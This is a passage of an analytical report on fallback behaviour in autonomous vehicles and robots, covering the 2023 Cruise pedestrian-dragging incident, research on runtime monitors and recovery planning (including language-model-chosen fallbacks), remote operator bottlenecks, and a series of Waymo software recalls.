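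These incidents show why collision avoidance alone is too narrow a test of a fallback. A stationary vehicle is less likely to hit anything, but it can still delay an ambulance, and its software would need to recognise the emergency to get out of the way. We can't estimate from these incidents how often stopping does harm, because the collection leaves out uneventful stops.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

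A collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows the danger of a vehicle moving again after it has stopped. A human-driven car struck a woman and threw her in front of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to Fortune (2024), the robotaxi ran over her and stopped, but its software wrongly classified the event as a side-impact collision. The robotaxi then tried to pull over while she was still underneath and dragged her 20 feet (about 6 metres), causing severe injuries. Cruise published findings from an outside review that described the same movement and distance.

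In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Cruise describes its Collision Detection Subsystem, software that detected collisions and chose what the vehicle did next. In many cases the vehicle would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. The recall covered 950 driving systems. Cruise told NHTSA that the subsystem could make a vehicle pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

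The engineering firm Exponent investigated why this happened. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the vehicle misjudged its location and did not recognize that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. Exponent found no fault in the sensors. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her.

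The subsystem had detected a collision, and the vehicle had stopped. The failure came in the last step, choosing a fallback for this situation. Pulling over can be sensible after a side impact in the middle of a busy road. Here, it required knowing where the woman and the kerb were, and the software was wrong about both.

A rule that keeps the vehicle still after every collision would have prevented the dragging. It would also leave vehicles in traffic after minor bumps, where they could cause a second crash or block an ambulance. A company can reasonably accept these risks, since a person under the vehicle is in much greater danger. It still has to decide how long the vehicle should wait and who may move it.

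### Backup controllers and improvised responses

A backup controller, such as the one in a Simplex system, keeps the robot moving under control when an immediate stop is impossible or unsafe. A drone in flight, for example, cannot safely switch off its motors. But the event that triggered the alarm may also have removed the information the backup needs.

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) studies this problem with a simulated drone that estimates its position from camera images. If the vision system fails, the drone can still measure its tilt and velocity but can no longer determine its position. During a landing, its backup can use the remaining measurements to level out and climb away. This works only if the drone starts high enough and has open air above it, and the backup cannot check either condition.

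Maguire and colleagues instead let the emergency module in their simulated car work out a response during the emergency. The module tries an action, measures how fast the reconstruction error of the camera image is rising, and uses the results so far to choose the next action. It looks for actions that make the error fall, or at least rise more slowly. For example, braking in front of an unfamiliar obstacle slows the rise because the obstacle stops growing in the image.

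In the tests, the module needed about 30 measurements and less than two seconds to find a response that avoided objects the car had never seen in training. It needs no prepared list of emergencies, but it relies on familiar views being safer than unfamiliar ones. A car could make its view more familiar by turning away from an odd-looking obstacle into a lane where another vehicle is approaching.

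A robot arm can often move back after a failure. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) describes a method for vision-language-action models in which the arm retraces its recent path towards an earlier position after the system detects a failure, and the unchanged policy tries again. On a benchmark of long tasks, simply doubling the number of steps allowed raised three models' success rates by only 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points. The failure detector learns from runs labelled as successful or failed, so nobody has to demonstrate recoveries. However, retracing a movement returns only the arm to its earlier position and does not undo other changes, such as a spilled drink.

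Different failures need different repairs. In *ForkCast* (2026), for example, a new camera view may help when an object is hidden, but when an object has moved, the arm has to correct its motion. At regular points, the method either lets the policy continue or applies one of several predefined repairs. If a new failure needs a repair that is not on the list, even the best choice from the list will not help.

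### Keeping a recovery route open

A fallback that is safe in principle may no longer be possible when the alarm comes. For example, a drone halfway across a busy road may not have enough height or time to reach a field. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone avoid this with a form of model predictive control (MPC), a method that plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again.

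Their fallback-safe version computes two plans at every step, one for the task and one for an emergency, and both begin with the same action. The emergency plan may use only measurements that do not depend on the learned vision system. It must lead to a recovery set, a set of states in which the robot can remain safe without that system, such as standing on the ground in a field. It must also work for every disturbance and every vision error within stated limits. If an alarm comes after the shared action, the robot carries out the rest of the emergency plan.

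Keeping an emergency plan ready changes the robot's behaviour before anything goes wrong. In one simulation, the drone had to cross a road where it must not land. It slowed down while it could still land on the near side, and crossed once it had found a plan for landing on the far side. A simpler controller that looked for an emergency plan only after the vision system had failed crash-landed the drone in the forbidden area. The drone tests assumed a monitor that never made mistakes.

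A more realistic test used an imperfect alarm. A simulated aircraft had to taxi within 6 metres of the runway's centreline, guided by a network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings. In deployment, the aircraft also encountered rain, snow and darkness, and its fallback was to brake to a stop. The researchers calibrated an autoencoder's alarm threshold on 100 runs and tested it on 900 others. With the permitted risk set at 10%, the aircraft did not leave the permitted area in any test run. More than 80% of the runs in which the fallback took over would otherwise have ended in failure.

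Most of the conformal thresholds described earlier limit only false alarms. This one limits missed detections, because the researchers calibrated it on runs in which the vision system had failed. If m is the number of such runs and δ the chosen risk, the guarantee for the whole system is:

P(safe run) ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(m + 1) − V

V, the total variation distance, measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how much the vision failures in service differ from those in calibration. With δ = 0.09 and m = 99, the guarantee is 90% if V is 0 and 60% if V is 0.3. A new kind of vision failure could bring V close to 1, and then the formula guarantees nothing. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that V has no tight limit without further assumptions.

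The recovery set also relies on the simulation's assumption that a stopped aircraft is safe. On a real runway, that would depend on whether another aircraft was about to land. The method has no way to return to normal operation after an alarm, so a person or another system has to decide when the aircraft may move again.

### Using a language model to choose the fallback

Some hazards depend more on what is happening in a scene than on its geometry. A flat roof may be a good emergency landing site for a drone, but not if the building is on fire. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, use a language model to make this kind of judgement. Their system, AESOP, first uses a small model to compare a description of the scene with descriptions from normal flights. If the scene is unusual, a larger model decides whether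 the drone can carry on or should go to one of several prepared recovery areas.

The larger model takes time to answer, so AESOP plans for the wait. It keeps every area that was available at the time of the alarm within the drone's reach, usually by slowing the drone down. In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the area that the language model chose. A planner that ignored the model's delay succeeded in 23% of them, and one that started looking for a route only after the system detected danger succeeded in 15%.

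The 100% success rate does not mean the model always chose well. In a separate test with written descriptions of an air taxi's surroundings, the language model GPT-4, when told to reason step by step, called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous cases and 10% of harmless ones. Without this reasoning, it called for a fallback in only 65% of dangerous cases.

Reasoning also made the answers slow. The drone simulation assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds, but GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning took 18.9 seconds on average in the hardware tests. At its average speed of about 2.5 m/s, the drone would fly 47 metres in that time. GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds but wrongly called for a fallback in 28% of harmless cases.

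Newer models may balance speed and accuracy better. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) tested models that also read images, using 40 harbour scenes. Models that answered in under ten seconds recognised most of what slower models did. The chosen model picks a cautious path from a set that stays in navigable water, or tells the boat to hold its position, until a human takes over. Ten seconds is a reasonable wait for a slow boat in open water but far too long for a car approaching a junction.

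*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) introduces FORTRESS, which avoids most of the wait by doing the slow work in advance. During normal operation, one model marks possible landing sites in images, and another lists about ten broad kinds of danger, such as heat or nearby people. After an alarm, a fast program compares descriptions of places along the route with these dangers, and a planner looks for a safe path. The table gives average times on a real drone.

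| Task | When it runs | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Mark possible landing sites | Before the alarm | 5.82 |
| List possible dangers | Before the alarm | 3.68 to 15.65, depending on the model |
| Check for those dangers | After the alarm | 0.011 |
| Plan a route | After the alarm | 1.28 |

The danger check's accuracy depended heavily on which model turned descriptions into numbers. On data from a walking robot in a room under construction, balanced accuracy was 0.90 with one model, but only 0.73 and 0.66 with two others. It reached as high as 0.87 when a reasoning model was asked about each scene directly, so the main advantage of preparing in advance was speed.

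FORTRESS can recognise a danger that never appeared in the robot's data, such as a person on a ladder, if it resembles one of the listed kinds of danger. People must still describe suitable types of fallback, such as landing on an empty roof. Ganai and colleagues say the system does not yet handle moving goals, changes in surface friction or wind.

### Remote operators

Many fallbacks stop the vehicle and call a human. Remote help is rarely fast enough to prevent a collision that is seconds away. It works best after the vehicle has reached a place where it can wait, so its success depends on how long that place stays safe.

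According to Kröger and Brettin, a remote operator has to work out why the vehicle stopped, whether the cause is gone, and whether moving would be safer than staying. This requires reliable live data from the vehicle and its surroundings, a stable connection and enough time. The operator may have to make a difficult decision moments after a monotonous stretch, perhaps while several vehicles need attention. Kröger and Brettin consider mistakes likely but expect them to become less common with experience. One operator gave a wrong answer when a Waymo robotaxi requested help at a school bus.

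EU rules allow a fully automated vehicle to leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause is gone. Kröger and Brettin find hardly any regulatory guidance for cases where the cause remains or the vehicle has only partly recovered. National rules also differ. In Germany an operator can suggest another manoeuvre, while in Switzerland only a driver at the scene may move a vehicle that cannot leave by itself.

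### When many vehicles need help at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic signals across a large part of San Francisco. By Waymo's account, its robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote operator to confirm that they can go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many sent requests at about the same time that a backlog built up, and the waiting vehicles added to the congestion. Tandon and colleagues also describe human drivers swerving around automated vehicles that had stopped abruptly during a power cut.

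This can happen even if the operators normally have plenty of spare capacity. As an invented example, suppose a fleet has 600 robotaxis, and each asks for help once every five hours on average. Operators then receive an average of two requests per minute. If each request takes an operator about a minute, six operators are enough, since only about 2% of requests have to wait under standard queueing assumptions.

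That result assumes that the requests are independent. Let N be the number of vehicles, p the chance that a given vehicle asks for help in a particular minute, and ρ the correlation between any two vehicles' requests. The variance of the number of requests per minute is:

Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

With 600 vehicles and p = 1/300, the average is two requests per minute whatever the correlation. If the requests are independent, the standard deviation is 1.4, so a minute with more than six requests is rare. With a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation is 11. A company that looked only at its average workload would not notice the difference.

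Now suppose that a power cut affects an area with 300 of the robotaxis. Each reaches a dark signal after every three minutes of driving and requests help at one signal in ten. If all of them kept moving, they would send ten requests per minute, but the operators can answer only six. The queue therefore grows until 120 vehicles are standing still and the other 180 send only six requests per minute. Each request then takes about 20 minutes, and two-fifths of the vehicles are stationary at any moment even though they handle nine signals out of ten without help.

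In the chain, the power cut mainly reduces the probability that help arrives in time. If that probability drops from 0.9 to 0.3 and the others stay at 0.95 and 0.9, coverage falls from 77% to 26%. The last probability may fall too, because a stop that is harmless for one vehicle can be harmful when many vehicles stop together. Tandon and colleagues list a 2023 incident in which about ten robotaxis stopped at once in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked its narrow streets. They recommend that disabled vehicles pull over to a safe area before stopping, though the Cruise collision shows that pulling over also has risks.

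Waymo said afterwards that it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment and was now adapting them to its larger fleet. It began giving its vehicles specific information about power cuts so they could cross dark signals more decisively. It also said it would improve its emergency plans and coordination with city officials and first responders.

If vehicles in the invented fleet asked for help at one dark signal in 50 instead of one in ten, they would make two requests per minute, which six operators can handle. Keeping the old rule would require at least ten operators, four of whom would have little to do on most days, and more than ten to keep waits short. But with fewer requests, humans would have fewer chances to catch mistakes. The 300 vehicles would cross about 6,000 dark signals an hour, so even one misjudgement per 1,000 crossings would mean six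 misjudgements an hour.

Information about power cuts helps only with power cuts. A flood or a large evacuation could cause a similar rush of requests for a reason that the new software does not recognise. If the mobile network failed, the vehicles could lose their connection to the operators just when they needed help, and extra operators would make no difference.

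## What robotaxi software recalls show

In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its robotaxis files a recall report with NHTSA, the road-safety regulator. The cars can often stay on the road during a recall. Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, owns its whole fleet and sends new software to every car. Electrek (2026) calls such a recall "functionally equivalent to a bug fix" that reaches all vehicles at once. The reports are public and include the failure, the change made to fix it, and the dates.

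Three Waymo recalls filed between December 2025 and June 2026 concern school buses, flooded roads and freeway construction zones. In each case, similar failures occurred after a fix. The recall reports do not specify which parts of Waymo's software are learned, so they describe failures of a whole driving system rather than of one policy.

### School buses

Texas drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus showing its stop signals. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, describes cars that stopped or began to stop for such a bus, then drove on too early. The software has features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. After a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, it sometimes treated the waiting car as an obstruction to the bus and made the car drive on.

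The features had not caused this behaviour in earlier versions of the software, so an update to one part created a failure in another. For coverage, these incidents belong in N, the situations that the system handled until somebody changed it.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first event. The new software no longer prioritized clearing the way over staying stopped for the bus. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, the last on 14 November, and knew of no collisions.

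Violations continued in Austin, where the school district has cameras on all its buses. Waymo's cars averaged 1.5 violations a week there during the school year up to 20 November, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test. Waymo's cars committed two or three more violations after the test, according to a district official cited in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

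The count of violations in Austin rose from 20 on 1 December to 24 by mid-January, with the latest on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Four violations in six weeks is about 0.7 a week, less than half the earlier rate. But schools were closed for part of that time, and numbers this small can easily fall by chance.

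Some of the incidents probably had causes other than the fault in Waymo's recall. By 1 December, Waymo had 20 citations from Austin alone, but it attributed only 12 to that fault. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that schools in Atlanta recorded nine violations from May 2025 onwards. Any that occurred before the August release need a different explanation. In one Atlanta incident, a car stopped beside a bus, then drove around the front of it and past students who were getting off. Waymo told ConsumerAffairs, for *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle. If so, a new priority for staying still would not have helped, because the car had not detected the signals that required it to stay stopped.

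The incident of 12 January had yet another cause. The car stopped correctly, but its request for human help led to the violation. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, confirms that a remote assistant gave the car a wrong answer. The empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and it then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

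On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query is not a finding that the fix failed. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete.

Even if most incidents came after the fix, that would not prove the fix failed, because the two periods differ in length. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix on 17 November 2025, and almost a year passed between that date and the query. Suppose there were 10 incidents in those nine weeks and 15 in the following 50. Then 60% would have come after the fix, although the weekly rate would have fallen from 1.1 to 0.3. But if all 15 had happened by the end of February, the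 rate over those 15 weeks would have been one a week, only slightly lower than before. NHTSA has marked the total counts as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), so outsiders cannot tell which example is closer to the truth.

Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. Bot Mutiny could not check this claim, but if it is true, it is good evidence that the later changes worked. The period includes roughly 20 school weeks, excluding the summer holidays. By the rule of three, the citation rate was below about 0.15 a week with 95% confidence, a tenth of Austin's rate in autumn 2025. This assumes that Waymo's cars still meet as many buses as before and that the cameras still catch violations. If Waymo's claim is true, it would also mean that fixing the problem took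 several patches over four months or more, rather than the single update in the recall.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The water swept it into a creek, according to AccuWeather's *Multiple Waymos drive into Atlanta floodwaters, marking second incident in a month* (2026). The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

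Waymo's first patch, begun on the day of the incident, used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and conditions where faster roads were more likely to flood. Waymo could do this within hours because it did not have to change how a car responds to water. The filing, dated 6 May, described the final remedy as still in development, and NHTSA asked for an amended report once Waymo could describe the remedy.

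The weather controls depended on timely warnings. On 20 May, a weather station in Atlanta measured more than four inches of rain in two hours. Waymo told FOX 5 Atlanta that one of its cars got stuck in floodwater before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert and before the company's own triggers took effect (*Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*).

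A journalist was riding in another of the cars that afternoon. As she described in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), it got stuck three times:

- First, it tried to pull over for safety and drove into a flooded church car park. A remote agent had to reverse it out.
- About 15 minutes later, it entered a flooded road at normal speed, stopped for several minutes and then got out by itself.
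- Finally, under a bridge, it chose the lane with more water while other cars were getting through in the next one. An agent reversed it out again.

In the first case, the car's fallback failed. Pulling over is usually the cautious choice, but the rain that made the road dangerous had also flooded the place where the car tried to wait. It is unclear whether the recall would have covered this case, because the defect it describes is limited to higher-speed roads. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about floods with other causes, such as a burst water main, which no weather alert would predict.

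Waymo then suspended service in six cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). Even a suspension can come too late. Before Waymo paused its San Francisco Bay Area service on 18 November 2026, it had tracked an approaching storm and reduced its fleet. But one car blocked a flooded junction and another was disabled in the street before or around the time of the pause, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026 after* (2026). It is unclear whether Waymo has completed the final remedy.

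### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. It describes two groups of events about a month apart.

In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operation learned of and responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo says the cars may have entered the construction zones because the software put avoiding other freeway hazards ahead of staying out of the zones, because it failed to recognise them, or both.

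Both groups would appear as "entered a construction zone" in a list of failures, but a patch for one may not cover the other. Better information about planned closures helps a car that is about to take a closed ramp much more than a car already on the freeway that steers between cones to avoid something else. All the cars run the same software, which helps explain the size of the groups. If one car fails at a site, the next is likely to fail there too, until the company notices and intervenes.

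Waymo stopped freeway driving again on 19 May. It installed new software on all its driverless cars between 16 and 29 June. The software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also changed its procedures so that remote assistants could do more for a car that had entered a zone. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June and announced the return of the service on 30 July, starting in Phoenix, according to SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026).

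Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways and called its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that the department pointed to three cars that had entered closed construction zones in Burlingame on separate occasions. Waymo halted freeway driving nationwide and filed a new recall on 19 November. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that the recall covers 4,488 vehicles and follows 11 entries into closed lanes. By late November, Waymo had no final remedy and its cars were still off freeways.

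The June software may still have prevented many entries, but the recall reports do not include the number of construction zones the cars passed before and after the update, which would be needed to judge this. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

On the same day, Waymo filed a second recall, about junctions where a person directs traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes the collision that led to it, in which a car followed an officer's directions and something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had completed the software update for this recall on 6 November.

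### Which step failed

These failures occurred at different steps. A car can fail to recognise what is in front of it, recognise it and do the wrong thing, or act on a person's mistake.

| Event | Failure, as far as the accounts settle it |
|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 (the recall) | Wrong action after recognition |
| School bus in Atlanta, 2025 | Missed recognition of the signals, by Waymo's account |
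| School bus in Austin, 12 January 2026 | Human error, after the car had stopped |
| Flood in San Antonio, April 2026 | Wrong action after recognition |
| Floods in Atlanta, May 2026 | Late warning; not settled whether the cars detected the water |
| Closed ramps in Phoenix, April 2026 | Missed recognition |
| Cones in the Bay Area, May 2026 | Missed recognition, wrong action, or both |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | Not settled |

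An OOD detector would have been little use in at least two of these cases. School buses are familiar to Waymo's cars, which the company says encounter thousands of them every week, and the recalled software went wrong after the car had already yielded. In San Antonio, the car detected the water and slowed down. Both cars responded wrongly to something they had already detected, so an extra alarm would have added no new information. Choosing the right response is hard, because a car that stops abruptly on a 40 mph road may be hit from behind.

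The recall reports do not show whether the situations in the other events were out-of-distribution, because Waymo does not describe the training data there. Freeway roadworks are common, but a particular arrangement of cones, lorries and closed lanes may be so rare that the training data contained almost no examples of it. Deep water on a fast road at night or in heavy rain may be similarly rare.

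Waymo's recalls also cannot show how well other companies' patches last. In the 2023 Cruise collision, the car likewise detected an impact and then took the wrong action. Semafor reported that at least a hundred robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu stopped abruptly in traffic in China in April 2026, but the report did not explain the cause or describe any fix. Comparing companies by their number of recalls would be misleading, because the company whose cars drive the most will tend to encounter the largest number of rare failures, even if its cars are the safest.

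### Low crash rates and repeated failures

The strongest evidence in Waymo's favour is its crash record. The company says that in the cities where it operates, its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers and 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) gives these figures and adds that analyses by the news website Ars Technica and the newsletter *Understanding AI* support the claim that the cars are safer. According to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, Ars Technica examined incidents that Waymo had reported publicly, so its independent analysis still relied on the company's data.

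Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about two million a week, according to NHTSA's *Investigation*, which opened the agency's first school-bus inquiry. That is plenty for comparing injury crashes, but less than the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock give for comparing deaths.

A fleet can have a low crash rate despite the failures in the recalls because the rate does not count most of them. Waymo knew of no collision from the school-bus fault, and the car in the San Antonio creek was empty. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars committed 1.5 school-bus violations a week in Austin, or about one for every 1.3 million miles driven by the whole fleet. An injury count would have been the same with or without these violations.

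Robotaxis can have a low overall rate of injury crashes even when a fault is causing injuries. In a hypothetical example, human drivers and robotaxis cover the same distance. The human drivers have 100 injury crashes, one of them near a school bus, and the robotaxis have 20, five of them near school buses. The robotaxis have 80% fewer injury crashes overall but five times as many near school buses. An engineer checking a school-bus patch needs the figure for crashes near school buses, even though a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis at all would care most about the overall figure.

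The average also combines different software versions and different roads. The release that caused the school-bus fault was in wide use for about two months, too short to change a total built up over years. A comparison in which most of the miles come from city streets is weak evidence about freeways.

Waymo claimed that by 17 November 2025 its updates had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. This could be true. Austin's cameras led to more than 7,000 violations for vehicles of all kinds, compared with Waymo's 24. But a fair comparison would divide each number by how many times those vehicles met a stopped bus.

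An assistant chief of the school district's police told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of the people who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second. Waymo did badly by that standard, but the standard is harsh for a fleet that drives far more than any one person. The comparison is more useful for showing how the two kinds of driver improve. A fine changes the behaviour of one driver out of many thousands, while Waymo can correct its whole fleet within two weeks, but every car has the same fault until Waymo finds the right correction.
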